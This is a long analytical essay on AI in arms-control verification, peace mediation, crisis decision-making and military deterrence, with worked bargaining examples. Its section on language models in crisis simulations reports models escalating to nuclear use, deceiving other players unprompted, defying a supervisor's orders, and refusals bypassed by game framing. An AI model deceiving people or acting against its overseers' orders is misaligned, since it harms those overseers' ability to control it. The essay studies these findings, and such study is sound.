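Small-scale cheating would be much harder to detect. A satellite cannot tell whether a re-entry vehicle contains a nuclear warhead or is a decoy, although counting the vehicles still sets an upper limit on the number of warheads. A country could put an inflatable missile in an empty silo. Because orbits are predictable, it could also load a real missile when no satellite was overhead. Morić and Korda cite an estimate that loading one large Russian missile takes about 12 hours, so satellites would have to pass more often than every 12 hours.

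Cheating on a large scale is riskier because each secret loading is another chance to be caught. If each loading had an independent 10 per cent chance of detection, a state would have a 90 per cent chance of getting away with one but only about a 0.5 per cent chance of getting away with all 50. This is reassuring when two states each have more than a thousand deployed warheads, since a few extra would make little difference. It would be much less reassuring under an agreement to abolish nuclear weapons, where a few hidden warheads could matter enormously.

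False alarms are also likely, because a crane beside a silo could be there for maintenance. Morić and Korda would look for unusual patterns over a long period instead of treating each sighting as proof. They would also create a joint commission, like the one under New START, where either side could ask for an explanation. They consider a refusal to explain better evidence of cheating than most of what inspectors find.

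Conventional weapons are harder to count than silos because they are more numerous, they move, and they can be hidden in buildings such as barns. Kemp's more modest proposal applies to weapons that the two sides have already withdrawn from the front. Sensors around a storage site would detect anything that entered or left, so monitors could tell whether those weapons had moved without finding every tank in the country.

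The technology for remote nuclear verification is more advanced than the political agreement needed to use it. Russia had offered to keep New START's limits for another year if the United States did too. Washington declined because it wanted a better deal that included China, and six months after the treaty expired the two governments were not in talks, according to *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026), a report in the Russian newspaper Kommersant. China, whose arsenal is much smaller, was still reluctant to join a deal in November. After the three countries' leaders met in Shenzhen that month, *Russian Nuclear Arsenal Remains Vital to National Security Amid EU Militarization* (Blinova, 2026), an article from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, reported that they had agreed on the need to reduce nuclear risks. That shared aim does not limit any weapons or give anyone a way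 to check them.

### When proof gives away too much

An inspection detailed enough to prove compliance may also reveal military secrets. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) summarises research by Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman that identifies this as the main reason arms control is so rare. States need enough monitoring to trust each other, but a state may prefer to pay for an arms race if the monitoring reveals too much.

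New START's inspectors had to count warheads without seeing their design, so the host covered the re-entry vehicles and the inspectors counted the bumps in the cover. Russian inspectors objected to the hard covers on American Trident missiles because they feared the covers could conceal more than eight warheads. Mobile missiles raise a more serious difficulty, because data that proves how many launchers a state has may also show an enemy where to strike them. Morić and Korda would let the host hide or remove the launchers' markings when the launchers leave their base on patrol, which protects the launchers but makes the count less certain.

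The best measurements for verifying an arms agreement settle one question and reveal little else. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) gives the example of a 1987 treaty that banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the SS-25, which looked the same from the outside. Inspectors distinguished them by measuring the neutrons that their warheads emitted. Such tests are rarely possible in biology. According to War on the Rocks, a fermenter may produce beer, vaccines or biological weapons, and inspecting it could expose a company's trade secrets.

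AI could in principle make inspections less intrusive. A computer at an air base could analyse detailed images, send inspectors only the number of bombers, and delete the images. But the host would have to believe that the computer kept no copies, and the inspectors would have to believe that the host had not altered the program.

### Whose algorithm?

Each side has good reason to distrust a program the other built. Its developers could have trained it to overlook their own camouflaged guns, or to mistake the other side's lorries for rocket launchers. Even honest developers may have many more pictures of enemy equipment than of their own, and the program would then probably make more mistakes about one side than the other. Letting both sides inspect the program would help them trust it, but would also let each army practise hiding from it.

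Fujimoto and Benz point out that traditional verification relies on physical measurements that trained experts can check independently, and that methods for explaining the inner workings of AI models are not yet mature enough to provide conclusive evidence. They are writing about verifying military AI systems, but the same problem arises when AI is used to verify agreements. Two governments can calibrate a neutron detector against a known source, but they can test an image classifier on thousands of pictures and still not know how it will classify a new kind of camouflage.

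Sharing the evidence is therefore safer than sharing conclusions drawn from it. Both sides could receive the same original images and analyse them with their own software, and human monitors would investigate where the results differed. Morić and Korda favour commercial satellite images partly because a government can publish them without revealing what its spy satellites can do. Kemp wants trusted outsiders to run the sensors and help analyse the data, possibly from a centre in a third country. The OSCE's experience suggests the parties will argue about the data anyway. Its public reports often listed violations without naming who was responsible, which allowed each side to quote them selectively and blame the other.

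Who runs a monitoring system also affects whether it looks neutral. In Ukrinform's *Zelensky explaining how ceasefire can be monitored*, the Ukrainian president proposes tracking violations with satellites, drones and joint American and Ukrainian intelligence. Russia would have little reason to trust accusations from a system that its enemy helps to run, even if they were correct.

### When silence gives the answer away

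A monitor that favours one side can also harm that side by accident. The example in *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* shows how large the harm can be. An attacker does not know whether a defender is strong or weak, and can launch a major attack, a minor attack or none. A major attack pays off only against a weak defender. While the attacker considers both types equally likely, its best choice is a minor attack, which gives either type of defender a payoff of 2.

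The next case adds an AI that knows the defender's strength, can prove it publicly and acts to help the defender. If the defender is strong, the AI announces this, the attacker does nothing and the defender gets 3. If the defender is weak, the AI stays silent. But the attacker knows that the AI would have announced a strong defender, so it takes silence as proof of weakness and launches a major attack, which leaves the defender with −10. The defender's average payoff falls from 2 to −3.5, even though the AI is always accurate and honest.

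The harm disappears if the AI can commit to not revealing the answer before it learns it. A ceasefire agreement can create a similar commitment by specifying in advance what the monitors will publish and when. They might report every day whether there is artillery in the buffer zone, but never how many troops are behind it. Without such a rule, a monitor that helped Ukraine by certifying three sectors of the front as well defended would give Russia reason to suspect that the fourth was weaker.

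### The wars that verification can prevent

Verification is most useful when both sides would keep an agreement if they trusted each other, as in the ceasefire example. Katzke and Futerman call this situation a trust dilemma and contrast it with a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side gains by cheating whatever the other does. The ceasefire becomes a prisoner's dilemma if a side that breaks it alone gets 12 instead of 6, because A would then break it even if it were certain that B would not.

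In that case, detection helps only if it leads to punishment. If A expects B to comply and every violation is punished, a penalty of more than 2 is enough to deter A from cheating. If monitors catch only half of violations, the penalty has to be more than 4. Chatham House argues that any monitoring of Russia should include a means of punishment, because Russia has persistently violated post-conflict agreements. Kemp similarly argues that without consequences, technology merely provides "real-time reporting of bad behaviour".

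Verification does little to restrain a ruler who profits from war, or to help two governments that cannot reach a deal because they disagree about who would win. It also helps little when power is shifting, because a rising state's compliance today is weak evidence of what it will do once it is stronger. In a civil war, monitors could tell rebels who had disarmed that the government had broken its word. But the rebels would already have given up the weapons they needed to respond, so the information would be of little use unless someone outside the country was willing to act.

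## Using AI in mediation and crisis decisions

AI could help before a peace agreement is reached, either by taking over some of a mediator's reading and consultation or by advising the leaders who decide whether to keep talking or fight. Mediators already use AI in several peace processes, but hardly anyone has measured whether it changes the outcome. Researchers have much more often measured the advice that models give in a crisis, but almost always in simulations.

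### What mediators use AI for

Mediators in a long negotiation have to keep track of many documents. CSIS's *AI and the Future of Conflict* suggests that AI could organise these documents, map the parties and the issues that divide them, track proposals across drafts, and generate scenarios that give negotiators more options.

Tracking drafts is probably the safest of these tasks, because people can check the result. If a delegation changes "all heavy weapons" to "all registered heavy weapons" on page 40, software can highlight the change and a lawyer can compare the two versions in a minute.

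Mapping positions is riskier because there is no original to check the map against. Jankin, Perdomo and colleagues (2026), in *AI and the New Shape of Democratic Power and Peace Processes*, describe how AI could search news, social media, historical records and diplomatic messages for the main actors, their grievances, and potential spoilers (people who might wreck a deal). If the program wrongly labels a militia leader as a spoiler, mediators may leave out someone whose consent they need. Even a correct list would be useful to anyone who wanted to arrest the people on it. Jankin and colleagues want AI to assist political judgement, not replace it.

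Mediators also use AI to consult far more people than would fit in a negotiating room. In a digital dialogue, participants answer open questions on their phones, and software groups similar answers, shows where people agree and summarises the result. According to *Leveraging AI in peace processes* (Wählisch and Kufus, 2025), the first AI-powered digital dialogue took place in 2020, when the UN asked hundreds of Yemeni civil society representatives about a ceasefire, the peace process and humanitarian needs.

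### From question to result in Libya

The UN's mission in Libya held a series of these dialogues between 2020 and 2022. It invited the public, held additional sessions for young people, and asked participants about security, the economy and politics. Participants called for an end to foreign intervention and for unified national institutions. The mission published the results, and Stephanie Williams, then the UN's special adviser on Libya, took them to the negotiating parties and included them in briefings to the Security Council.

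The public's answers therefore reached the negotiators, but it is much harder to tell whether they changed anyone's position. Foreign governments and Libyan commanders had the power to meet these demands, but nothing obliged them to.

The people who answer an open call are also not a random sample of the country. According to figures cited by Wählisch and Kufus, about two-thirds of people in urban Colombia had steady internet access at the end of 2020, compared with less than a quarter in rural areas. At those rates, a country with equal urban and rural populations would have roughly three-quarters of its internet users in urban areas, even if most of the fighting was in rural ones. CMI, a Finnish peace foundation, tried to make it easier to take part in Yemen by letting people answer with WhatsApp voice messages, which a language model then helped to analyse.

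Wählisch and Kufus used to work for the UN and now advise CMI, so they know these projects well, but their account is not an independent evaluation. A large literature does not necessarily provide one. *Artificial Intelligence and Peacebuilding* (2025), a review by the International Panel on the Information Environment (IPIE), draws on more than 600 articles and lists four current uses of AI: early warning, digital dialogue, crisis mapping for humanitarian work, and reducing polarisation online. The list describes what people do with AI but does not measure how much violence they prevented. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* makes a similar point about public debate, where speculation and demonstrations are common but relatively few studies test whether language models help.

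### The Habermas Machine

Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) ran one of those few tests, a set of experiments with 5,734 people in the United Kingdom, and published it in *Science* as *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*. They used the Habermas Machine, a Google DeepMind system named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas.

In groups of about five, each person privately wrote a short opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model turned the opinions into many possible group statements. Another predicted how each member would rank them, and the program used these predictions to simulate an election. The members then ranked the leading statements themselves, criticised the winner in private, and ranked a new set that took account of their criticism.

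To compare the system with people, Tessler and colleagues recruited 75 groups and randomly chose one member of each as mediator, who was paid a bonus for every statement the group preferred to the machine's. Participants preferred the machine's statements 56 per cent of the time, a narrow margin over mediators who were amateurs rather than professionals. The comparison also left out the round of criticism.

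Opinions also moved closer together. Tessler and colleagues measured agreement as the gap between the shares of a group on each side, so a group split three to two scores 20 points and one split four to one scores 60. Agreement rose by about eight points on average, equivalent to one person changing sides in one out of five discussions. In groups that only read each other's opinions, agreement did not change.

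The AI may not be the only cause of this convergence. When groups preferred a human mediator's statement to the AI's, they converged in a similar way. The benefit may come from consulting each person privately and then drafting a common text, which human mediators can do without AI.

A later test with 200 people, chosen to represent the British population, produced a similar rise in agreement. Support for reducing the number of people in prison went from 60 to 75 per cent, but views on Brexit did not change.

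### Why armed parties are different

Tessler and colleagues think the results could apply outside Britain, and that may well be true for civilians discussing public policy. But armed parties have reason to lie about what they want, as Fearon explains, and the study's participants had little reason to.

In the earlier bargaining example, A would accept anything above 50 of the 100, and B would concede up to 70. Suppose each side tells a confidential program its limit, and the program proposes the midpoint whenever the limits overlap. If both are honest, the program proposes 60. If A claims to need 60, the program proposes 65 and A gains 5. B has the same reason to understate what it would concede, and a program that writes better sentences doesn't remove this incentive for either side. If A claims to need 62 and B claims it can go no higher than 58, the program finds no deal, although the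 actual bargaining range is 20 points wide.

A party could exploit the Habermas Machine in much the same way. Minorities made up 29 per cent of the groups on average, but their opinions had a weight of 36 per cent in the revised statements. This extra weight protects sincere dissenters but also rewards a delegation that exaggerates its objections.

In a group of five volunteers, a statement can win even if one member dislikes it, but a peace deal needs the consent of every party strong enough to wreck it. A militia that dislikes the settlement can go back to war. Wählisch and Kufus add that peace talks are often more about building trust between people who have harmed each other than about reaching a conclusion, and they do not think anyone can automate or speed up that process.

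### Language models in charge of governments

Armed forces and foreign ministries are exploring AI for crisis decisions, and several researchers have tested how language models behave in a crisis. In an influential early experiment, Rivera and colleagues (2024) tested five models, including GPT-4, Claude 2 and Llama 2. In each simulation, eight copies of one model each governed an invented country for 14 days, choosing from 27 actions that ranged from negotiations to nuclear attack. The researchers ran each simulation ten times (Elbaum and Panter, 2025, *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*). All five models escalated at first, and none de-escalated during a simulation. Peaceful actions were still more common than escalation, and nuclear attacks were rare.

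In 2025, Xu and colleagues reported similar behaviour from 12 newer models. According to Fujimoto and Benz's summary, models deceived others without being told to and launched nuclear strikes against a supervisor's orders, and better reasoning did not prevent this. Such results show that these failures are possible, but not how often to expect them.

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) used a more elaborate game in which GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash led rival nuclear powers. The models played 21 games, with 329 turns in total. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced what it would do, and then privately chose an action, which could differ from the one it had announced. Claude used tactical nuclear weapons in 86 per cent of its games, Gemini in 79 per cent and GPT-5.2 in 64 per cent.

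All-out nuclear war was much rarer. Gemini chose it once. GPT-5.2 reached it twice, but both times it had chosen a lesser nuclear step, which the game's random accidents turned into all-out war. The models could also choose from eight kinds of concession, from a minimal one to complete surrender, but no model chose any of them.

Deadlines seemed to make GPT-5.2 much more likely to escalate. It used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of its games without a deadline and in every game with one. Payne acknowledges that the games with deadlines also had different scenarios, so he cannot fully separate the two effects. In several games with deadlines, the opposing model predicted continued restraint, based on GPT-5.2's record, just before GPT-5.2 escalated. An AI adviser that made the same mistake in a real crisis would widen the gap between the two sides' expectations, which is one of the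 causes of war Fearon identifies.

The game may have encouraged escalation. In some scenarios, a country could lose its allies by backing down, and every game ended with a winner. No humans played, so the results cannot show whether people would have been more careful, but Payne cites an earlier US–China wargame in which language models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts.

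Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, tested models in a role closer to that of an adviser. They asked eight models to recommend an action to a real country and collected about 380,000 answers on 151 scenarios, 76 of which were about escalation. In the escalation scenarios, the share of answers that recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons ranged from 8 per cent for ERNIE to 23 per cent for GLM, both Chinese models. Almost all of these answers recommended threats rather than use. Gemini recommended nuclear use most often, in 1.9 per cent of its answers.

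Payne's results are higher partly because a game gives a model many chances to escalate. A model with an independent 1.9 per cent chance of nuclear use on each of 15 turns would use nuclear weapons in about 25 per cent of games. That is still far below Payne's 64 to 86 per cent, so the setting probably matters too.

The advice was also unstable. Jensen and colleagues asked every question five times with the options in random order, and on escalation a model gave the same answer all five times for only 43 per cent of prompts. A leader who asked once could not know whether the model would give the same answer again. Seven of the eight models recommended nuclear options most often when advising North Korea.

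Presenting a decision as a game can also hide a model's refusals. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) reports that several models, particularly Claude Sonnet, refused to answer when asked directly whether to launch a nuclear strike. All nine models tested took part when the same decision was presented as a move in an academic game.

### Turning the escalation down

Elbaum and Panter argue that users can control much of this behaviour without technical skill. They repeated Rivera and colleagues' game with Mistral-7B, a small open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run), and ran it ten times with each setting. They scored a peaceful step such as disarmament as −2 and a nuclear attack as 60. The model's average escalation score was 6.37 with no intervention. When they told it to write down de-escalation strategies before acting, the average fell by 57 per cent.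 Reducing the model's temperature, a setting that controls how random its answers are, from 1 to 0.01 cut the average by 48 per cent. Adding a 50-word summary of research on escalation cut it by only 8 per cent.

The de-escalation instruction also reduced nuclear actions to zero. However, the original rate was only 0.08 per country per game, or about six actions across all ten games, and one or two games could account for most of them. The score also does not measure whether a country achieved its aims, as Elbaum and Panter acknowledge, so a model that gave way to every demand would score very well.

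They conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature. Their results come from one small model and one scenario, so they support only the narrower claim that a model's aggression can depend heavily on how someone sets it up. That helps users who want restraint, but others can ask for boldness just as easily. When Jensen and colleagues added sentences describing a threat to the state's survival and raising a nuclear strike as a possible response, three of the eight models recommended nuclear options more often.

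### From simulated leader to real adviser

*Computer says, "war"* (Erskine and Miller, 2026) distinguishes AI that could start a war on its own, for example by automatically responding to a cyber attack, from AI that advises the people who decide. In Rivera's and Payne's experiments, the model's choice took effect immediately, so the experiments resemble the automated response more than the adviser. Most nuclear-armed states have said that humans will control any decision to use nuclear weapons, so a language model is more likely to influence such a decision by giving advice.

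Whether a model's advice makes a leader more or less likely to use force depends on how often she would use force without it. Suppose a model recommends force in 20 per cent of crises, and a leader follows its advice half the time and otherwise relies on her own judgement. If she would have used force in 10 per cent of crises without the model, she now uses it in 15 per cent, but if she would have used it in 30 per cent, she now uses it in 25 per cent.

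Simulations with no human players cannot show what a leader would have done without the model, or how often the leader would defer to it. Erskine and Miller expect deference to be a problem because people tend to trust and follow a computer's advice, which is called automation bias. They think fluent language makes this bias worse, because users may believe that the model has weighed the evidence and the ethics as a person would. A model can also influence a decision without recommending anything, for instance by leaving a workable compromise off a list of options.

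Simulations are more useful for comparing models under identical conditions, and for finding what changes their advice, such as a deadline or the name of a country, than for estimating how a model would affect a government. To estimate that effect, researchers would have to put officials through the same simulated crises with and without the model, and even then the officials would not be facing a real war.

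### Persuasion can serve either side

A good mediation tool finds wording that people will accept, and that skill is dual-use. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg and colleagues, June 2026) reported that AI out-persuaded debate champions and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real-money donations. Persuading a stranger to donate is presumably much easier than persuading a commander to disarm. But a government could use the same skill to win its own public's support for a settlement or an invasion.

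Tessler and colleagues trained the Habermas Machine to write statements that a whole group would endorse. They tested whether biased statements explained the changes in participants' opinions and found no evidence that they did. But whoever controlled a similar system could train it to favour one side's terms while still producing text that reads like a fair summary. As with monitoring software, the parties to a peace process would want someone they both trusted to repeat the test.

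### Checks before using a tool

A mediation team can test for many of these problems before a negotiation starts:

- Find out whom the tool would reach. Wählisch and Kufus say the UN did this before each digital dialogue. If most of the fighters and their families are offline, the team will need to interview people in person too.
- Plant some errors. The team could make 20 small changes to an old draft agreement and count how many the tool finds. Even if it finds all 20, it could plausibly still miss up to about 14 per cent of changes, so a lawyer should keep reading the drafts.
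- Ask the same question several times, in each party's language, and with the parties' names swapped. Wählisch and Kufus cite research in which GPT-3.5 gave death tolls for Israeli airstrikes that were 34 per cent lower on average in Hebrew than in Arabic. Newer models may not have this flaw, but it is easy to check.
- Decide what the tool must never store. In Myanmar, cyber units linked to the military infiltrated activist forums and used participants' data to retaliate against them. Wählisch and Kufus kept no phone numbers or internet addresses in their own dialogues. A party's private bottom line needs at least as much protection.
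- Settle who will receive the results, and what they will do with them, before asking the public anything. People who never hear back have little reason to answer again.
- Let participants correct the summary. Groups that used the Habermas Machine preferred the statement revised after their criticism to the original about two-thirds of the time.

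## Deterring attack with AI-enabled forces

A mediator can do little with a government that expects to gain more by attacking than by talking. Armed forces hope AI can change that expectation by making an attack so damaging to the attacker, or so likely to fail, that nobody attempts it. This could well work against some attackers. But the same technology can make fighting cheaper, and a state that sees a rival gaining an advantage may attack while it still can.

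### The case for AI as a deterrent

Surveillance is the least controversial part of the case. *Wargame of Drones* (Lin-Greenberg, 2022) describes "deterrence by detection", a theory proposed by the strategists Mahnken, Sharp and Kim. Drones spot an adversary's troops as they gather, and the defender moves its own forces into place before the attack. The attacker loses the advantage of surprise and, if it knows this, may call off the attack.

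Cheap autonomous weapons could make an attack fail. The Belfer Center's *Code, Command, and Conflict*, written by a Harvard study group, argues that such weapons let armed forces project power precisely and cheaply, which makes their threats more credible without a large mobilisation. For example, uncrewed boats could let the US Navy operate in contested waters near China without risking sailors or expensive ships.

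Faster decisions by the defender would deny an attacker a quick victory. Admiral Brad Cooper, who led the American campaign in the 2026 Iran war, said that AI tools let commanders make "smarter decisions faster than the enemy can react", according to Arab News. Cooper was talking about winning a war already under way, but the prospect of facing such commanders might also deter an enemy from attacking.

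Some people in the AI industry make the more ambitious argument that if one side is clearly superior, the other has no reason to attack. Katzke and Futerman quote a 2024 essay by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, which calls for a coalition of democracies to use AI to achieve "robust military superiority". In September 2026, Amodei called for AI development to slow down.

The earlier example of deterrence by denial shows how these advantages could combine. A held 40 of the 100 and was tempted to attack because war was worth 50 to it. Suppose B's surveillance and drones cut A's odds of winning from 0.6 to 0.52 and raise A's costs from 10 to 15. Either change alone would still leave war worth more than 40 to A, but together they reduce its value to 37, so A does better to keep its 40.

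A has to know this before it attacks, and AI is unusually hard to assess from outside. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) points out that planes and missiles can be counted but AI cannot, and that even its developers measure its capabilities imprecisely. Two governments may therefore reach different conclusions about who is stronger. One might also enter a crisis without knowing that hackers had compromised its systems. B could demonstrate what its forces can do, but A would then learn how to counter them. Japan faced much the same dilemma in 1904.

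AI could also mislead a government about its chances in a war. Renic (2026), in *AI-optimized violence and the suffocation of moral and political wisdom*, argues that software can count equipment and money but is poor at assessing morale, will and luck, so its precise-looking estimates may create false confidence. In 2022, both Russian and Western experts widely expected Russia to overwhelm Ukraine quickly. People made that error, however, and Renic concedes that they have a dismal record of predicting wars. Supporters of military AI can reasonably reply that software only has to predict better than people do. Rendall and colleagues cite several researchers who hope it will, because it may be less prone to the emotions and mental limits that distort human judgement.

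### When cheaper weapons leave less room for a deal

In the example above, AI increased the attacker's losses. It can also reduce them, because a state that sends machines loses fewer soldiers and may lose less expensive equipment. A Predator drone cost just over $4 million, while a crewed MC-12 with similar capabilities cost $17 million and carried four people. UNIDIR's *Armed UAV in Conflict Escalation and Inter-State Crisis* (2023) warns that armed drones may lower the political threshold for using force by making it seem less risky.

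In the basic bargaining example, where war costs each side 10, the bargaining range runs from 50 to 70. If autonomous weapons cut the cost to 3 a side, the range shrinks to between 57 and 63. A disagreement about A's odds then needs to exceed only 6 points, rather than 20, to rule out a deal. Suppose A puts its chance of winning at 0.65 and B puts A's chance at 0.55. When war costs 10 a side, A wants at least 55 and B will concede up to 65, so they can settle. When it costs 3, A wants at least 62 but B will concede only 58, so no deal is possible.

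Lower costs can also upset an arrangement long accepted by both sides. If A holds 55 of the 100 and war is worth 50 to it, A is better off not fighting. If lower costs raise the value of war to 57, A will demand more or fight.

Supporters have a good reply to this second problem. Weapons that make war less costly for A may also make it harder for A to win if B has them too, and here a small drop in A's odds is enough to prevent war. If B's drones cut A's chance of winning from 0.6 to 0.57, war is worth 54 to A, and A keeps the peace. Better surveillance could also help with the first problem by bringing the two sides' estimates closer together. If the gap falls from 10 points to 5, a deal is possible even when war costs each side only 3.

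They can also question whether autonomous weapons keep a country's losses in war low. Both sides in the Ukraine war use drones and AI heavily, yet it still caused most of the world's battle-related deaths in 2025. These weapons may spare some soldiers, but a country at war also loses civilians, towns and trade. The danger is greatest when a leader wrongly expects losses to be low.

B's threat to destroy an invasion fleet is easier to believe if B would lose only some drones by carrying it out, which supports the Belfer Center's argument. But a threat that puts so little at risk reveals little about how much B would sacrifice if the drones failed. In Lin-Greenberg's wargames, as described in Military Times' *Will the rise of drone warfare unintentionally drag the world into more* (2019), participants sometimes preferred a crewed bomber to an uncrewed one because sending a crew showed that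 they had "skin in the game". Many teams asked to send both.

### Losing a drone and losing a crew

Uncrewed systems may make a crisis less dangerous once it has begun. In October 2015, Turkey shot down a Russian drone and Russia took no visible action. A month later, Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet, and Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria. Lin-Greenberg designed his experiments to test whether the absence of a crew explains this kind of difference.

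He divided 28 people with military experience into seven teams and asked each to act as American military planners. In the scenario, a fictional country called Katunia shoots down an unarmed American reconnaissance aircraft during a territorial dispute with a US ally. Four randomly chosen teams learned that the aircraft was a Predator drone. The other three learned that it was a crewed MC-12 and that all four people aboard had died. Each team had 30 minutes to plan a response.

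All three teams that lost a crew recommended a military strike, but none of the four that lost a drone did. If three of the seven teams would have recommended strikes whichever aircraft they lost, the chance that those would be exactly the three that lost a crew is 1 in 35. The teams' discussions also suggest that the crew was the reason. One drone team agreed that "We are not going to war over a Predator", while a colonel whose team had lost a crew said "The gloves are off".

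Only seven teams took part, and the crewed version of the scenario also involved four deaths. Lin-Greenberg therefore surveyed 158 American officers, varying whether a pilot was killed, captured or rescued. On average, the officers wanted a stronger response to the loss of a crewed aircraft than to the loss of a drone, even when the pilot survived.

Each experiment begins after a country has sent an aircraft and lost it, so the results support a claim about escalation after a loss, not the broader claim that drones prevent war. In an earlier abstract of the paper, Lin-Greenberg argued that drones make states use force more often but limit how far each crisis escalates. Suppose a state has ten incidents a year with crewed aircraft, each with a 5 per cent chance of starting a war. If drones lead to 30 incidents a year but cut the chance to 1 per cent each, the expected number of wars a year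 falls from 0.5 to 0.3. If they cut it only to 2 per cent, the number rises to 0.6. Nobody has good real-world estimates of how often such incidents happen or how likely each one is to start a war.

Restraint can also invite attacks. In another of Lin-Greenberg's wargames, players were more willing to shoot down a rival's drones because they expected little retaliation. He also accepts that a state may run out of patience after repeated losses. In his later book, quoted in MIT News' *How drones are altering contemporary warfare*, he warns that the spread of drones "does not suggest that drones prevent war".

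The drones in these experiments had human pilots, and people may react differently to autonomous ones. MIT Better World's *Of Arms and Algorithms* describes another of Lin-Greenberg's findings, that security experts are more likely to retaliate when a rival's AI kills their troops by mistake than when a human analyst makes the same mistake. He suspects they are angry that the rival left a life-or-death decision to a machine. So uncrewed aircraft may calm a crisis, but letting AI choose their targets could make it worse.

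### What AI has done in Ukraine and Iran

Recent wars provide much better evidence about what AI does in combat than about whether it deters attacks. Ukraine's former deputy defence minister, Yuriy Myronenko, said that AI analysed more than 50,000 video streams from the front each month and helped put targets on a map. According to the Belfer Center, Ukraine used software from the American company Palantir to combine commercial satellite images with secret intelligence, which helped it strike Russian positions accurately during the liberation of Kherson.

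Cooper said that AI shortened processes in the Iran war from hours or days to seconds, while humans made the final decisions about what to shoot. Faster targeting isn't necessarily more accurate. Arab News reports that an American strike on a girls' school in Minab killed at least 168 people, most of them children. The United States has not said whether it used AI in that strike, so outsiders cannot tell whether software contributed to the error.

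Deterrence had failed in both countries before anyone used AI to choose a target, and neither war can show whether AI-enabled forces have discouraged an attack elsewhere.

Supporters of military AI can still argue that the war in Ukraine will deter future invaders by showing how badly an invasion can go. Three years after its full-scale invasion began, Russia had not met its military and political objectives. But foreign aid, Ukrainian morale and Russian mistakes affected the fighting too, so it is hard to know how much AI contributed to this outcome. A government thinking of invading its neighbour might also conclude that it should buy the same systems before attacking.

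### Attacking before the balance shifts

If B is building a defence, A has a reason to attack before it is ready. Suppose A and B will divide a prize worth 100 this year and another worth 100 next year, and a war now would decide who gets both. A would win with probability 0.6 and lose 10 by fighting, so war now is worth 0.6 × 200 − 10 = 110 to A.

If B's new AI-enabled forces will cut A's chance of winning to 0.05 by next year, a war then would be worth 0.05 × 100 − 10 = −5 to A. B makes the offers next year, so it could offer nothing and A would accept. Peace could therefore give A at most this year's whole prize of 100. Fighting now is worth 110 to A, so it fights. If A's chance will fall only to 0.3, a war next year would be worth 20 to A, and B would have to offer at least that much. Peace could then give A as much as 120, so the two sides can avoid war. In this example, A fights now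 if its chance will fall below 0.2.

This is the commitment problem again. If B gave up this year's prize and promised A 15 of next year's, A would get 115 and B would get 85. A war now would leave B with only 70. Both would prefer this deal to war, but next year B would gain 15 by breaking its promise, and A could do nothing about it.

Katzke and Futerman argue that a rival of the United States might attack data centres and chip factories if it thought American AI was about to make its nuclear deterrent useless. The rival could limit the attack to hacking or conventional weapons, hoping that the United States would not respond with nuclear ones. Having this option might make war more likely, because a limited attack looks less suicidal.

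The likelihood of such a war depends heavily on how sure the rival is of the threat. Patell and Guest point out that the rival may doubt whether a decisive AI advantage is possible, whether the United States is about to get one, and whether the United States would use it to threaten the rival's survival. If the rival gave each of these an independent 50 per cent chance, it would see only a 12.5 per cent chance that all three were true.

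In the example, suppose A thinks its odds may fall to 0.05 but will otherwise stay at 0.6, in which case a war next year would be worth 50. If B gives up all of this year's prize, A prefers peace unless it is more than 80 per cent sure its odds will fall. If B gives up only 70, A attacks once it is more than 20 per cent sure. A rival that doubts its odds will fall is therefore much easier to reassure, but B may still have to make large concessions now.

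The example also assumes that victory settles the matter, which makes the case for attacking look stronger than it is. A strike on data centres might delay a rival's AI project by only a few months, and the rival would then have the technology and a grievance. Patell and Guest report wide disagreement about the overall risk, with Dan Hendrycks and his co-authors at the high end and Zachary Burdette and his co-authors at the low end. Burdette has also worked with Hiwot Demelash on a framework for assessing the danger, *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*.

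### Making restraint believable

If B could make its promise binding, A would have no reason to attack. Patell and Guest examine how the United States might make a binding promise not to use AI to threaten other states' survival. They argue that spending money would not be enough to show good intentions, because a rival could not use the spending to tell a peaceful state from an aggressive one. A peaceful state would pay to avoid a preventive war, but an aggressive one would pay at least as much, since it has even more to gain from being left alone until it is stronger.

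A deposit is more likely to work, because it changes what the state wants to do later. B could place assets worth 20 with a third party and lose them if it broke its promise. B would gain 15 but lose 20 by breaking it, so A could believe the promise.

However, AI might also make the future far more valuable than the present. Suppose next year's prize is worth 1,000 instead of 100. War now is worth 0.6 × 1,100 − 10 = 650 to A, so even if A gets all of this year's prize, B must promise it at least 550 next year. By then A's chance of winning is 0.05, war is worth only 40 to it, and B could save 510 by breaking the promise. The deposit would have to exceed 510, more than five times everything the two sides have to divide today. Patell and Guest call this the power shift problem. It affects reputations too, because a state that dominates the world may not care what others think of it.

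Intentions can change too. A new government might not share its predecessor's restraint, and the people who made the promise may become more ambitious once they have the power to break it. Regular diplomacy can help a rival notice such a change but may not help it respond.

A more radical option is to build AI systems that cannot or will not help threaten another state's survival. Developers could write respect for sovereignty into the documents that specify how their models should behave. Rivals would then need proof that the models follow these rules, that nobody has since removed them, and that no undeclared data centre holds a secret model. The technology for verifying this is still immature, and a thorough inspection could reveal how to build the models.

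Patell and Guest reply that imperfect restraint is enough if it keeps a rival's fear below the point at which war looks worthwhile, and that several weak measures together might do that. The reassurance may also need to last only until the rival catches up. They cite the Cold War as a precedent for accepting less military advantage in return for safety, since the United States at some points designed its nuclear forces more for stability than for winning a nuclear war.

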